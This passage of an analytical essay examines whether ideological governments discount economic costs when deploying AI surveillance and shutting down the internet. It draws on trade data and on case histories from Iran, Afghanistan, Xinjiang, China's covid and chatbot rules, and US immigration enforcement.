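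Now suppose the software is worth 12, so the net cost is −2, but the cameras anger people and leave the ruler slightly less secure, with a security gain of −1. A ruler with no doctrine and a cost weight of zero compares the security gain of −1 with a weighted cost of 0 and doesn't deploy the cameras. A ruler with no doctrine and a cost weight of 1 compares −1 with −2 and deploys them, so in this case concern for the economy leads to surveillance.

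It is unclear how often real governments are in this position. Beraja and colleagues counted software products but did not measure their value, and the money spent on these contracts might have done more good elsewhere. They did look for harm to firms without contracts and found none. If anything, those firms benefited too. Beraja and colleagues attribute part, but not most, of China's political stability and success in AI to this cycle.

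In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) argue that autocracy still harms innovation in general, because censorship makes information harder to get and gives researchers less freedom to choose their questions. They think surveillance data could offset this harm in AI, but leave open which effect is larger. They expect the United States to keep its lead if progress depends on new ideas, but think China may overtake it if progress depends on large datasets.

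They also describe how China limits the drawbacks of censorship. Its censors leave up some criticism of the government and concentrate on posts that could lead to collective action, so the central government can still learn from the internet what local officials are doing wrong. A ruler who did not care about those drawbacks would have less reason to be so selective.

Surveillance can save a government money in another way. Xu (2020) compared changes in Chinese counties as digital surveillance systems spread, and found that local governments with the systems spent more on security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. A government that cannot tell its opponents from everyone else may have to keep the whole population content, but once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. A government that weighs costs and benefits this way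 leaves most citizens worse off.

### Who buys from China

The same group of economists studied the international market in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They collected 1,636 surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021, using the sources behind Feldstein's index and announcements from thousands of other companies. For the 100 largest economies, the average numbers of deals per importing country were as follows.

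| Supplier | Strong democracies (48) | Weak democracies and autocracies (52) |
|---|---|---|
| All exporting countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies therefore made about twice as many deals. They are also richer, so Beraja and colleagues controlled for each country's GDP and its distance from the exporter, and used trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, as a comparison. They report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but only relative to their other imports. These countries were about 4 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to buy other advanced technologies from a given exporter, but only about half a point less likely to buy surveillance AI.

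China's own sales show a much larger difference. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy, again relative to other technologies. For the United States, the figure was −1.5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both estimates are imprecise, so the contrast between the two exporters is uncertain. If we treat the estimates as independent, the 24-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 25 points.

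Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of unrest, whereas strong democracies did not. Their purchases showed no sign of rising before the unrest. This resembles the pattern among Chinese prefectures and again suggests that governments buy surveillance when they feel threatened. But the measure of unrest here is very broad, and includes expressions of disapproval and official investigations as well as riots.

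The data on deals come largely from company announcements, and American firms might not announce sales to dictators. But Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they left the United States out of their comparisons of China with other exporters. They know the price of only about 5% of the deals, so they cannot say whether ideological governments pay more or keep buying when prices rise. Their main category groups theocracies with secular dictatorships and flawed democracies, so it could not reveal even a large effect of doctrine.

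Price seems to matter to poorer buyers. Feldstein (2019) found that Chinese firms often offered their products with cheap loans, and named Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries that might otherwise have gone without. Uganda agreed to buy a face-recognition system from Huawei for $126 million. Cheap loans make these products easier to afford, so a country's purchase may reflect China's willingness to lend more than how the country's own ruler views costs.

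Companies in democracies also sell surveillance technology to governments that those democracies criticise. Saudi Arabia has bought mass surveillance systems from the British arms manufacturer BAE and face-recognition cameras from Japan's NEC, while China's Huawei helps build its "safe cities". The sellers profit and Saudi citizens bear the consequences, so an elected government that considers only the effects on its own country has little economic reason to stop such sales.

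### Sanctions and military budgets

If ideological rulers discount economic loss, sanctions should work less well against them. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, who assembled the best-known collection of sanctions cases, judged about a third of them at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed 40 of these successes and accepted only five. They disagree mostly about when to credit sanctions for a concession that might have happened anyway or might have resulted from military force. Hufbauer's group also found that autocracies concede less often than democracies.

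We would expect this if the claim were true, but autocrats also have reasons to resist that have nothing to do with doctrine. They can pass the losses on to people who cannot vote them out, and they often control the smuggling that sanctions make profitable. In the theocracy model from an earlier section, even rulers without any beliefs become more religious under mild sanctions. To isolate ideology, researchers would have to compare doctrinaire autocracies with other autocracies that were as poor, as threatened and under as much pressure, and few such pairs exist.

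Success rates also leave out most of the governments that care about costs. Suppose a foreign power threatens ten governments with sanctions. Five back down at once, so it imposes sanctions only on the other five, one of which eventually gives way. A list of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 20%, although economic pressure changed the behaviour of six of the ten governments. The list includes only governments that resisted the initial threat, so they will look unusually stubborn whether or not they are ideological.

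Military spending is similarly hard to interpret. Autocracies tend to devote a larger share of their economies to the military than democracies do, but many have hostile neighbours or need to keep the army loyal, so a large share can reflect fear of invasion or a coup. The United States spent more than a third of its output on the military at the height of the Second World War, but few would conclude that Roosevelt was indifferent to prosperity.

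*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts North Korea's military spending at around 25% of national income, an extraordinary share for a country that is not at war. That is about $290 per person, out of an average income of about $1,150.

But North Korea publishes no reliable accounts, so outsiders must estimate both its military spending and its GDP. If it spends $7.5 billion, as the essay's figures imply, the share is 19% of a $40 billion economy but 30% of a $25 billion one. Prices add to the uncertainty, because the state pays conscripts very little and sets the price of most of what the army uses. Roughly a fifth to a third is therefore a better estimate than 25%. Any share in that range implies great sacrifice, but a ruler who cared nothing for doctrine might impose the same sacrifice out of fear of an American attack.

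### The price of internet shutdowns

Shutting down the internet costs a country money almost immediately, so it is a useful test of whether rulers will accept economic loss. A shutdown is not a use of AI, however, so it doesn't test whether costs restrain how rulers use AI. The KeepItOn coalition of civil society groups, cited in Internet Society (2026), defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes the internet inaccessible or effectively unusable for a particular population or place.

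Access Now (2026), the digital rights group that publishes the #KeepItOn coalition's findings, reported at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest number it has recorded. The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* gives totals of 304 for 2024 and 289 for 2023. Conflict was the most common trigger for the third year in a row, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026).

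The governments that shut down the internet have little doctrine in common. Tanzania cut off access for five days around its October 2025 election. India, a democracy, has for years been among the countries with the most shutdowns. Russia cut mobile internet in many regions during 2025, officially to hinder Ukrainian drones. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson 2026), Freedom House's latest survey of internet freedom, describes new barriers from governments "across the ideological spectrum". Iran and Afghanistan have also imposed shutdowns, but the other cases show that a government does not need a religious mission to accept the economic cost.

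The number of shutdowns is a poor measure of the economic loss a government accepts, because a few hours without mobile data in one district counts the same as a national blackout lasting weeks. To estimate the loss, researchers usually multiply the daily output of the internet-dependent part of the economy by the length of the shutdown and the share of the country affected. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, runs a public calculator that makes similar estimates.

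Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year and 5% of this depends on the internet. A national shutdown would cost about $14 million a day, or $68 million over five days. A researcher who instead assumed that a shutdown reduces the whole economy's daily output by 2% would get $27 million for the same five days. The first estimate is two and a half times the second, though neither assumption is obviously wrong.

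Both estimates may also be too high, because some customers buy the same things a week later, or too low, because they leave out street traders who take payment by phone and investors who build their next office somewhere more reliable. The cost of a partial shutdown is even harder to estimate. If a government blocks one messaging service, many people will switch to another or get round the block, and the loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the cost of a full shutdown.

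Comparing governments by their total losses would be misleading even if the estimates were exact. If a country with a $4 trillion economy, roughly the size of India's, cut off a district producing 0.1% of its output, the same 5% dependence on the internet would mean a loss of about $550,000 a day. The national shutdown in the small country costs 25 times as much in dollars, and 1,000 times as much as a share of national income. India often confines its shutdowns to a state or district, so even a large number of them may cost the country little. They can still badly hurt the people who live there, but most of the voters who could punish the government live elsewhere.

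Shutdowns also differ in what governments expect to gain from them. A government that believes a shutdown will stop drone attacks or keep it in power may accept a heavy loss even if it cares a great deal about money. A shutdown for a purely moral purpose during a quiet period would be better evidence that doctrine drove the decision, because the security gain is small.

### The missing dataset

No public dataset appears to measure ideology, cost and AI deployment together. Feldstein's index covers deployment but neither cost nor ideology. The Chinese purchasing data show when and where agencies bought surveillance technology, but only under one ruling party. Collections of sanctions cases were not designed to track AI.

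A better dataset would score each government for doctrine, from 0 to 1, using evidence unrelated to costs. It would record how intensively the government used each AI system, and when it cancelled, limited or withdrew one. It would also need changes in cost that the government did not cause, such as a worldwide rise in chip prices. Sanctions are less suitable because foreign governments impose them in response to behaviour. For example, the United States restricted trade with certain Chinese companies partly because of abuses in Xinjiang, so heavy surveillance there helped raise costs.

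Researchers could then estimate

deployment = a × doctrine + b × cost + c × (doctrine × cost) + effects of wealth, threat and regime type.

The coefficient on cost, b, should be negative, because higher costs discourage deployment. The claim that ideological rulers give less weight to costs implies that c, the coefficient on the interaction between cost and doctrine, is positive. If b is −4 and c is 3, an extra unit of cost reduces deployment by 4 points in a state with a doctrine score of 0 and by 1 point in a state with a score of 1. If c is 4, cost has no effect on the second state, which is the strong form of the claim. If c is zero and a, the coefficient on doctrine, is positive, that would mean doctrine makes rulers want the technology more without making them less sensitive to its cost.

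The main obstacle is that there are too few cases. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* finds only three states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and no statistical method can separate the effect of doctrine from those of wealth, threat and regime type with three cases. Comparing agencies within one country would provide more. If a country's morality police and traffic police both used face recognition and its price suddenly doubled, researchers could see which agency cut back more, while wealth, foreign threats and the form of government were the same for both. Researchers would still have to allow for differences between the two budgets, and they would need purchasing records as detailed as China's from governments that have strong reasons to keep them secret.

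## Case histories of surveillance and internet control

We can partly make up for the missing dataset by studying how a single government behaves as the economic costs of acting on its doctrine rise. Iran, Afghanistan and China each offer more than one such episode, and American immigration enforcement offers a comparison from a democracy.

Only some of these episodes involve AI. The internet shutdowns do not, and are included only as evidence of how much economic loss rulers will accept.

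### Iran's headscarf cameras

Iran has required women to cover their hair in public since the early 1980s, decades before it began using cameras to enforce the rule. Enforcement became much riskier in September 2022, when Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her and protests spread across the country. The crackdown on the protests killed more than 500 people, according to AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026).

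After the protests, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect uncovered women, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. AccessWDUN (2025) reported that UN investigators also found face-recognition software at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran and drones used to watch women in public places. The system also depends on users of a police app called Nazer, who can report an uncovered woman in a car, bus or ambulance, along with the time, place and number plate.

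Many governments use face recognition, but *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent* reports that the investigators called its use to monitor women's dress "unusual and extraordinary". Identifying a student without a headscarf has no obvious security benefit for Iran, so this is one of the clearest cases of a state using AI to serve a doctrine. Cameras also make enforcement less conspicuous than patrols, which draw a crowd when they force a woman into a van.

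Parliament wanted to go further with a new "hijab and chastity" law, which had 74 articles and was finalised and published on 30 November 2024 (Rudaw). It would have imposed heavy economic penalties on people and businesses that broke the dress code (Kahalzadeh, 2024, *The Islamic Republic of Iran's Chastity and Hijab Law*). On 14 December, the day after the law was due to take effect, the Supreme National Security Council stopped it. President Masoud Pezeshkian called it "ambiguous and in need of reform" (BBC, *Iran pauses controversial new dress code law*). The speaker of parliament later said the council had told him in writing not to enact the law for the time being.

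The council's job is to protect the state from foreign and domestic threats, so its intervention suggests that the leadership feared a repeat of the 2022 protests more than lost trade. If so, the rulers backed down mainly to protect their own security. They also gave up less than the headlines implied. They shelved the new penalties but kept the old law and the surveillance, which the UN investigators were still documenting three months later.

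Since then the authorities have relaxed enforcement further. Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* reports that the patrols have largely vanished from the streets and uncovered hair is commonplace, although the change is uneven. In September 2026, hard-liners were pressing for a clampdown while the country's top leaders warned of a public backlash. Hossein Taeb, the new head of the Basij militia, told commanders to handle the issue without harming internal cohesion. *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, 2026) describes a leadership divided over how, and even whether, to enforce the rule.

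Even so, the rulers do not appear to have abandoned the doctrine. Vahid Pourastad, in *حجاب در ایران* ("Hijab in Iran"), contrasts the state's tolerance of unveiled women during the 2026 war with new crackdowns in the weeks after it. Rulers who value a rule but accept only limited risk to enforce it behave this way. They relax enforcement when it becomes dangerous and resume it when the danger passes. Rulers unwilling to compromise would have kept the patrols on the streets during the war.

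The cameras have worked poorly. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that women kept defying the dress code despite them, and that the cameras did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, which reached all 31 provinces. The state put down the uprising with live ammunition, killing thousands of people once protesters threatened its hold on power. Its caution over headscarves therefore did not reflect a general reluctance to use force.

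### The 88-day shutdown

The government first cut off the internet on 8 January 2026, during that uprising. It restored connections gradually in February, then imposed a near-total blackout on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. UPI's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout* quotes NetBlocks' count of 2,093 hours of isolation by 26 May, the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history. Adding the January cut, Iranians had been offline for more than 110 of the year's first 147 days, according to heise's *Welcome back!*

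Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, estimated that the shutdown caused direct losses of $30–40 million a day and indirect losses of probably twice that, according to AP's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). NetBlocks estimated direct losses of about $3.29 billion over the 88 days, or $37 million a day, according to Independent Persian. These two main estimates of direct losses agree well, though they may rest on similar assumptions about how much of the economy is online.

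If Kolahi is also right about indirect losses, the full cost was between $8 billion and $11 billion. Iran's economy produced about $350 billion a year before the war, so the direct loss was almost 1% of a year's output and the full loss was 2 to 3%. This was a large loss for a country already under sanctions, bombardment and a naval blockade.

Ordinary people bore most of the economic cost of Iran's internet shutdown. The communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said about 10 million people have jobs that depend on the internet. In Tehran, a gigabyte at times cost around $7.50, which would have bought about 100 gigabytes before the shutdown. A censored national network stayed up, and senior officials had special SIM cards that still reached the global internet. Under pressure, the government extended these SIM cards to some professions.

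Some insiders may even have profited. Iranians use virtual private networks (VPNs) to get round censorship, and many users accuse the Revolutionary Guard of running the market. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that in August a government vice-president said nobody knew where 12 trillion tomans of VPN revenue had gone. That is about $54.5 million, or a day and a half of the shutdown's direct losses. The accusation is unproven, but the comparison shows how a policy that is ruinous for a country can still benefit a few people close to power.

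#### Doctrine, war or survival?

Officials called the blackout a military necessity, and it began on the day of the attack. But war cannot explain the January cut, which came seven weeks earlier. The restrictions began as a response to protests over the economy and a collapsing currency (ACLED, *Has Iran really restored internet access?*, 2026). The blackout also continued for almost seven weeks after what Pourastad calls a 40-day war, though the truce was fragile and the government could reasonably fear more strikes.

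Doctrine explains the timing of the blackouts less well than danger to the regime does. Iran's rulers have objected to much of what is on the internet for decades, and their objections did not grow on 8 January or 28 February, when the blackouts began. Doctrine may help to explain the permanent filtering of sites such as YouTube and Instagram, which the government imposed before the shutdown and continued after it.

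Iran's headscarf policy supports the same conclusion. During the war, the state tolerated uncovered women while paying tens of millions of dollars a day to keep people offline. If doctrine had guided both decisions, the state would probably have spent heavily on enforcing the dress code too. Rulers trying to stay in power would avoid a quarrel with half the population and prevent protesters from organising, as Iran's did. Regime survival is therefore the best single explanation, though the war also contributed to a lesser extent.

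We cannot tell from the shutdown how much the rulers mind economic loss. A government with a cost weight of 1 would have continued only if it expected security worth at least $3.3 billion. With a weight of 0.1, security worth $330 million would have been enough. After an uprising and the killing of the supreme leader in the first strikes, the rulers could plausibly have expected either amount. Of the four reasons why costs fail to restrain states, cost-shifting has the most direct support, because officials had exempted themselves from the worst effects. The rulers also seem to have been willing to accept large economic losses, since they could see the damage and continued the shutdown.

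Iran eventually began reopening its internet after a task force that Pezeshkian had set up voted to do so. The judiciary tried to halt the reopening and failed. CircleID's *Iran begins restoring internet after record 88 day blackout* reports that officials cited severe economic harm, including lost investment. Hashemi said the same, and in August he acknowledged direct losses and falling revenue in the digital economy, according to MTV Lebanon (2026).

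These admissions are useful evidence, since officials rarely volunteer that their own policy did damage. But Hashemi's ministry had its own interest in a working internet. The vote also came as negotiators seemed close to a more lasting truce, so the blackout's expected benefit was falling as its total cost rose. Analysts whom Reuters consulted thought the economy was at least part of the reason the government restored access (*Iran finally restores internet after nearly 90 days offline*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). One of them, Thomas Juneau of Chatham House, expected the government to cut access again quickly if protests or fighting returned.

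Satellite internet may soon raise the economic cost of cutting off the internet. On 30 September 2026, the deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. A Starlink terminal bypasses the cables and gateways the government controls. Cutting the power would stop banks, hospitals, water pumps and the state's own offices, and terminals with batteries might stay online anyway.

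Taken literally, the remark implies that the government would accept almost any loss. Digital Impact Lab reads it as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals, which seems more likely. In the material it reviewed, no other official repeated the claim, and a government can make a threat without taking the losses that carrying it out would bring. The threat would be properly tested if terminals became common and another uprising began.

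### The Taliban's cameras

When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the city had 850 security cameras. By the time the BBC visited the police control room for *Inside the Taliban's surveillance network monitoring millions*, the city had 90,000, or about one for every 67 residents. The system has an option to track people by facial recognition, and it classifies each face on screen by age, sex, and whether the person has a beard or a mask. That makes it AI surveillance, although the officers the BBC saw were mostly watching live video.

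The Taliban's interior ministry says the cameras are meant to reduce crime. It credits them and motorcycle controls with a 30% fall in crime between 2023 and 2024, but outsiders cannot check this figure. The police say that the morality ministry has no access to the system. Women in Kabul fear that it will be used to check their veils, and a classifier that detects beards and face coverings would help the government enforce its rules about both. But the Taliban also have security reasons to want cameras, including attacks by the local branch of Islamic State, and would probably have bought them even without a dress code.

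Taliban doctrine arguably should have discouraged the purchase. A 2024 morality law bans the media from publishing images of living beings, and the supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, forbids anyone to film him. Yet the Taliban accept images that help them govern, and the police film six million people every day.

In 2023 some analysts doubted the Taliban could afford a large-scale camera network, according to Privacy International's *Taliban plan large-scale camera network in Afghan cities*. The Taliban covered part of the cost by charging the people under surveillance. One resident told the BBC that officials demanded thousands of afghanis from every household and threatened to cut off water and power within three days if families refused. A woman with a job may earn only 5,000 afghanis a month, about $68. The police say contributions were voluntary and in the hundreds of afghanis.

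If Kabul's households average seven people and each household paid a modest levy of 1,000 afghanis, the total would be close to $12 million, or about $130 per camera. That could buy a lot of cheap hardware, though it would not cover the control room or staff wages. The case shows how weak a budget constraint can be when equipment is inexpensive and the state can force its subjects to pay. It is an unusually direct example of cost-shifting, one of the four reasons.

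The number of cameras may have grown more slowly since then. In September 2026 the interior ministry said the country had just over 100,000 cameras and that it was trying to add more in line with security needs, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Afghanistan (2026). If the earlier figure for Kabul was right, the rest of the country has very few. A lack of money might explain this, but so might unreliable electricity or the capital's greater importance to the regime.

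### Afghanistan's 48 hours offline

On 15 September 2025, a provincial spokesman announced that the Taliban leader had ordered an end to fibre-optic internet in Balkh province to "prevent vice". Within two days the cut had spread to at least nine more provinces. On 29 September, fibre-optic and mobile services went down nationwide for 48 hours. The best account of these events is *Out of reach* (2025), a briefing by the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) based on 111 interviews in 32 of the country's 34 provinces.

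Almost all banks closed immediately, money transfers stopped, and trucks queued at the Iranian border because customs officers could not process their papers. Health workers told UNAMA about patients who died because staff could not call a doctor, an ambulance or a relative who could fetch blood. These are individual accounts, not a national count, but they come from several provinces and describe the same failures.

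The state also suffered. Police had to use high-frequency radios and send messages by motorcycle, and passport offices stopped work because they could not reach the central database. The police also lost the pictures from the Kabul cameras if these were sent over the same fibre. One journalist told UNAMA that some members of the Taliban authorities had tried to flee and that others felt betrayed. Rumours of a coup circulated.

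#### Why the network came back

The Taliban gave a moral reason for the provincial cuts but never for the national one. The National's *Mobile and internet networks return to Afghanistan after nationwide shutdown* (2025) reports that the government denied imposing a ban and blamed worn-out cables. A day later, the government's spokesman denied a report that repairs had caused the outage. An unnamed official told the media that the prime minister had ordered the restoration, which would make little sense if worn-out cables had caused the outage.

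Dawn's *Taliban leader's speech lays bare 'Kandahar vs Kabul' divide* (2026) reports on a BBC investigation that offers a fuller explanation and describes two factions. Akhundzada and his loyalists in Kandahar want a strict emirate isolated from the modern world. Ministers in Kabul also want Islamic rule, but with trade and foreign contacts. According to insiders, Akhundzada ordered the shutdown and the Kabul ministers switched the network back on against his wishes. One expert called the ministers' action "nothing short of rebellion". The Taliban's spokesman called the BBC report "unfounded".

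Accounts of the ministers' motives differ. Asia-Plus' *Split within the Taliban* (2026) reports that they argued the blackout would cripple banking and state services, while Geo News (2026) emphasises the threat to officials' own privileges and income. Both outlets draw on the same BBC investigation, so they do not independently confirm each other. Only the first motive implies some concern for the country.

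Akhundzada himself may never have changed his mind. On the second day of the blackout, Afghanistan International's *Taliban Interior Minister Fails To Reverse Internet Ban* (2025) reported that he had refused a plea from the interior minister, Sirajuddin Haqqani, to restore access. Exiles run the outlet, and it relied on anonymous sources. If the report is right, misjudgement is a poor explanation for his stubbornness, because by then somebody had told him what was happening. He may have been unwilling to give up the ban at any economic cost, or willing to accept far more than 48 hours of disruption.

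The strongest example of a leader who ignores costs is therefore also a case in which costs overrode the leader's order within two days. The deployment rule treats "the ruler" as one person with one cost weight. In Afghanistan, the man who gave the order probably had a very low cost weight, while the men who controlled the ministries had a higher one. A forecast based only on the leader's beliefs would have been wrong about the policy.

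The reversal was only a partial retreat. McGraw Hill's *Afghanistan's Internet Blackout* (2025) cites UN experts who said the Taliban began restricting Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and X from 7 October. Blocking those platforms serves much the same moral aim while leaving banks, customs and the police connected. The Taliban had already made a similar compromise in the provinces, where they restored partial access for government offices, banks and the UN before other users. These compromises show that the movement accepts some trade-offs.

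Rulers can endure an internet shutdown for much longer when they have first protected themselves from it. Iran's blackout lasted 88 days, while Afghanistan's lasted two days. Iran had spent years building a national network that could run without the outside world, and its officials had special SIM cards. The Taliban had nothing comparable and cut off their own police. Ideological commitment is unlikely to explain the difference, since the Taliban are at least as doctrinaire as Iran's rulers.

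### Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, the relevant doctrine is national unity under the Communist Party. The party has treated many ordinary Muslim practices among the Uyghurs, such as growing a long beard, as signs of extremism. It also had a security motive after a series of deadly attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital.

From about 2016 the authorities in Xinjiang built some of the most intensive AI surveillance anywhere. A predictive policing system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones and flagged people for investigation, and officials sent many of them to detention camps. The researcher Adrian Zenz calculated from official budgets that the region's spending on domestic security nearly doubled in 2017, to about 58 billion yuan (almost $9 billion). That was roughly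 5% of the region's output.

It is unclear whether money later forced the government to hold back. By 2021, visiting journalists found fewer checkpoints and less razor wire, which is equally consistent with a tighter budget and with success. Cameras, camps and police stations are expensive to build and cheaper to run, so spending should fall after the first few years even if the rulers want as much control as before. Distinguishing the two explanations would require evidence of a cut that officials made for lack of money while they still thought the measure necessary, and no such cut is well documented.

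The budget was probably also a weak limit on surveillance in Xinjiang. Beijing pays for more than half of the regional government's spending, so local officials were largely using central government money. Xinjiang produces less than 2% of China's output, so even serious damage to its economy would look small to leaders in Beijing. The United States restricted exports to several Chinese surveillance companies in 2019 and has presumptively banned imports from the region since 2022, yet the surveillance system remains. Uyghurs suffered the most harm and had no way to make the leadership bear any of it.

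This case therefore supports the view that costs may fail to restrain a state, but cost-shifting explains much of the failure. Doctrine probably mattered mainly by increasing the benefit the party saw in detention. The party regarded ordinary religious behaviour as dangerous, so it saw reason to detain people whom a government worried only about bombings would have left alone.

### Rules for chatbots

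Beijing was more flexible when its doctrine threatened an industry it wanted. In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required companies to ensure that their training data was truthful and accurate. If a model produced forbidden content, the company had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. No developer could have promised to meet either requirement with the technology of the time.

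The regulator and six other agencies issued the final version that July. It required companies only to take effective measures to improve the quality of their data. It dropped the three-month deadline and the specific fines, and exempted research and products not offered to the public in mainland China. It still required companies to uphold "core socialist values" and still banned content that incites people to subvert state power.

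These rules govern AI and are not a surveillance system, though companies use AI to comply with them. The regulators seem to have weighed costs and benefits when they changed the rules, because they dropped requirements that could have crippled Chinese developers and kept the ones that protect the party. But the changes are a weak test of how much economic loss the party would accept to keep its political rules, because those rules may not cost much. Censorship at home has evidently not stopped two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, from finding customers abroad. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that their combined share of usage on the American marketplace OpenRouter rose from 4% in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026.

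The state also makes companies pay for much of the censorship. Chinese law holds platforms responsible for what users post, so platforms used to employ thousands of people to catch the sarcasm, puns and upside-down images that keyword filters missed. The Insider reports that AI now does most of this work and people handle only the most complex political cases. This has made the party's doctrine cheaper to enforce, so the party has had less need to choose between control and growth.

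### The end of zero-covid

China's zero-covid policy forced that choice more directly. For almost three years, local officials used mass testing and lockdowns to suppress every outbreak. Each person had a health code on their phone, and its colour determined whether they could travel, enter a building or leave home. The system flagged people automatically, though it probably relied more on simple rules than on anything we would now call AI.

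Whether China's zero-COVID policy was ideological is debatable. It began as a public health measure and saved many lives before vaccines were available. But Xi Jinping had made it a personal cause, and party media presented it as proof that China's system was superior to the West's. By 2022 it had become politically damaging for the party to admit that the policy no longer worked.

The economic damage was severe well before the policy ended. The economy grew about 3% in 2022, against a target of around 5.5%, and official youth unemployment reached almost 20% that summer. The system was also losing public trust. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that officials in Henan province turned health codes red for depositors who wanted to protest against the loss of their savings in rural banks. People who had accepted the code as a medical tool could now see that officials could use it against anyone.

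In late November, after a fire in a locked-down part of Urumqi killed ten people, protesters in many cities held up blank sheets of paper, and some called for Xi to resign. On 7 December the government announced the most sweeping relaxation of Covid rules since the pandemic began. The protests were probably not the only cause, since Beijing had already loosened some rules on 11 November, two weeks before they began. The Omicron variant was also spreading faster than officials could contain it, and the costs of the policy were rising.

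Economic losses did not quickly end China's zero-COVID policy. The leadership tolerated them for most of 2022. Misjudgement may explain part of the delay. Local officials risked their careers if they allowed an outbreak but seldom if they ruined a business, so their incentives and the information they sent to Beijing favoured continuing. The reversal was abrupt and poorly prepared, and many elderly people still lacked a booster dose.

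The retreat was also limited to the controls that were hurting the economy, and the leadership kept those that protected it from opponents. In mid-December the government shut down the national app that tracked people's travel, a rare example of a state withdrawing a working surveillance tool. At the same time, police detained some of the protesters and censors suppressed discussion of what had happened.

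### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Donald Trump campaigned in 2024 on a promise to carry out the largest deportation operation in American history. He made the promise before the government faced the costs of keeping it, so using it to identify the doctrine is not circular. The official motives are law enforcement, public safety and jobs for American workers. Many supporters also care about national identity for its own sake, so this is a reasonable example of an elected government pursuing an ideological aim.

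Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses AI in its deportation work. In April 2025, it gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials to choose whom to deport and to track their cases. Agents also began using a face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people in the street. In July 2025, Congress gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over several years. The Palantir contract equals 0.04% of that sum, so the price of the software could hardly have restrained the government.

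The larger cost is the loss of workers. In June 2025 Trump acknowledged that farms and hotels were losing good, long-serving employees who were almost impossible to replace. ICE told its officers to pause most raids on farms, restaurants and hotels. Economic loss had changed an elected government's policy almost at once, but within days supporters of the doctrine got the administration to reverse the pause.

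As in the split between Kabul and Kandahar, some officials in Washington minded the economic damage much more than others. The officials who minded it more prevailed in Afghanistan but lost in Washington that week. The two political systems are otherwise different. American employers could complain in public, journalists could report the dispute, and opponents could go to court. But the courts were an uncertain restraint too. In July a federal judge in Los Angeles barred agents from stopping people based on little more than their appearance, language or type of work, and in September the Supreme Court suspended that order.

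Immigrants who cannot vote bear the heaviest costs, as the third of the four reasons would predict. The government was quicker to accommodate those with more leverage when the cost fell on them. On 4 September 2025, agents detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Koreans, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Hyundai said the raid would delay the plant by at least two to three months, and South Korea had recently promised $350 billion of investment in the United States. Within a month, American officials had confirmed that Korean technicians could use short-term business visas to install equipment at such plants, while the farmworkers got no comparable assurance that autumn.

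## Case histories of weapons and war

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of ideologically driven governments deciding how much to spend on arms. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* classes three states as clearly fanatical, and two of them, Iran and North Korea, have each faced that decision for about four decades. Military AI has been publicly documented for only a few years, so much of the evidence has to come from the nuclear cases.

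### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

AI is much cheaper than nuclear weapons. A bomb requires enrichment halls or reactors, while a commercial computer module that costs a few hundred dollars can give a drone some ability to find its own target. AI is also harder to separate from civilian technology, because the same chips and software run delivery robots and factory cameras. It is harder to inspect, too. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, and seismometers detect nuclear tests, but a drone that chooses its own targets looks like one that a person steers, and a software update can turn one into the other.

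Foreign governments also punish states more for enriching uranium than for using targeting software. They have heavily sanctioned and bombed Iran over uranium, but none has cited another state's targeting software as its reason for going to war.

We can infer only a limited amount about AI from nuclear programmes. A government that stops nuclear work because it fears sanctions and air strikes may still go ahead with AI at a small fraction of the price. If a government keeps a nuclear programme going through a famine, ordinary penalties probably won't stop it using an AI system that it values as highly. But a bomb can deter an invasion, so few AI systems are likely to be worth as much to a ruler.

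### Iran's halt in 2003

Ruhollah Khomeini suspended the shah's nuclear programme after Iran's 1979 revolution because he thought it contrary to the spirit of Islam, according to *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026), a study of Iran's internal debate. The government revived the programme in the mid-1980s, after Iraq had attacked Iran with missiles and chemical weapons.

Khomeini had vowed to fight Iraq until its government fell, but he accepted a ceasefire in 1988. He explained the decision by quoting a letter from the commander of the Revolutionary Guard, who saw no chance of victory within five years unless Iran obtained resources that included nuclear weapons. The founder of the doctrine gave up one of its main aims after learning what it would require.

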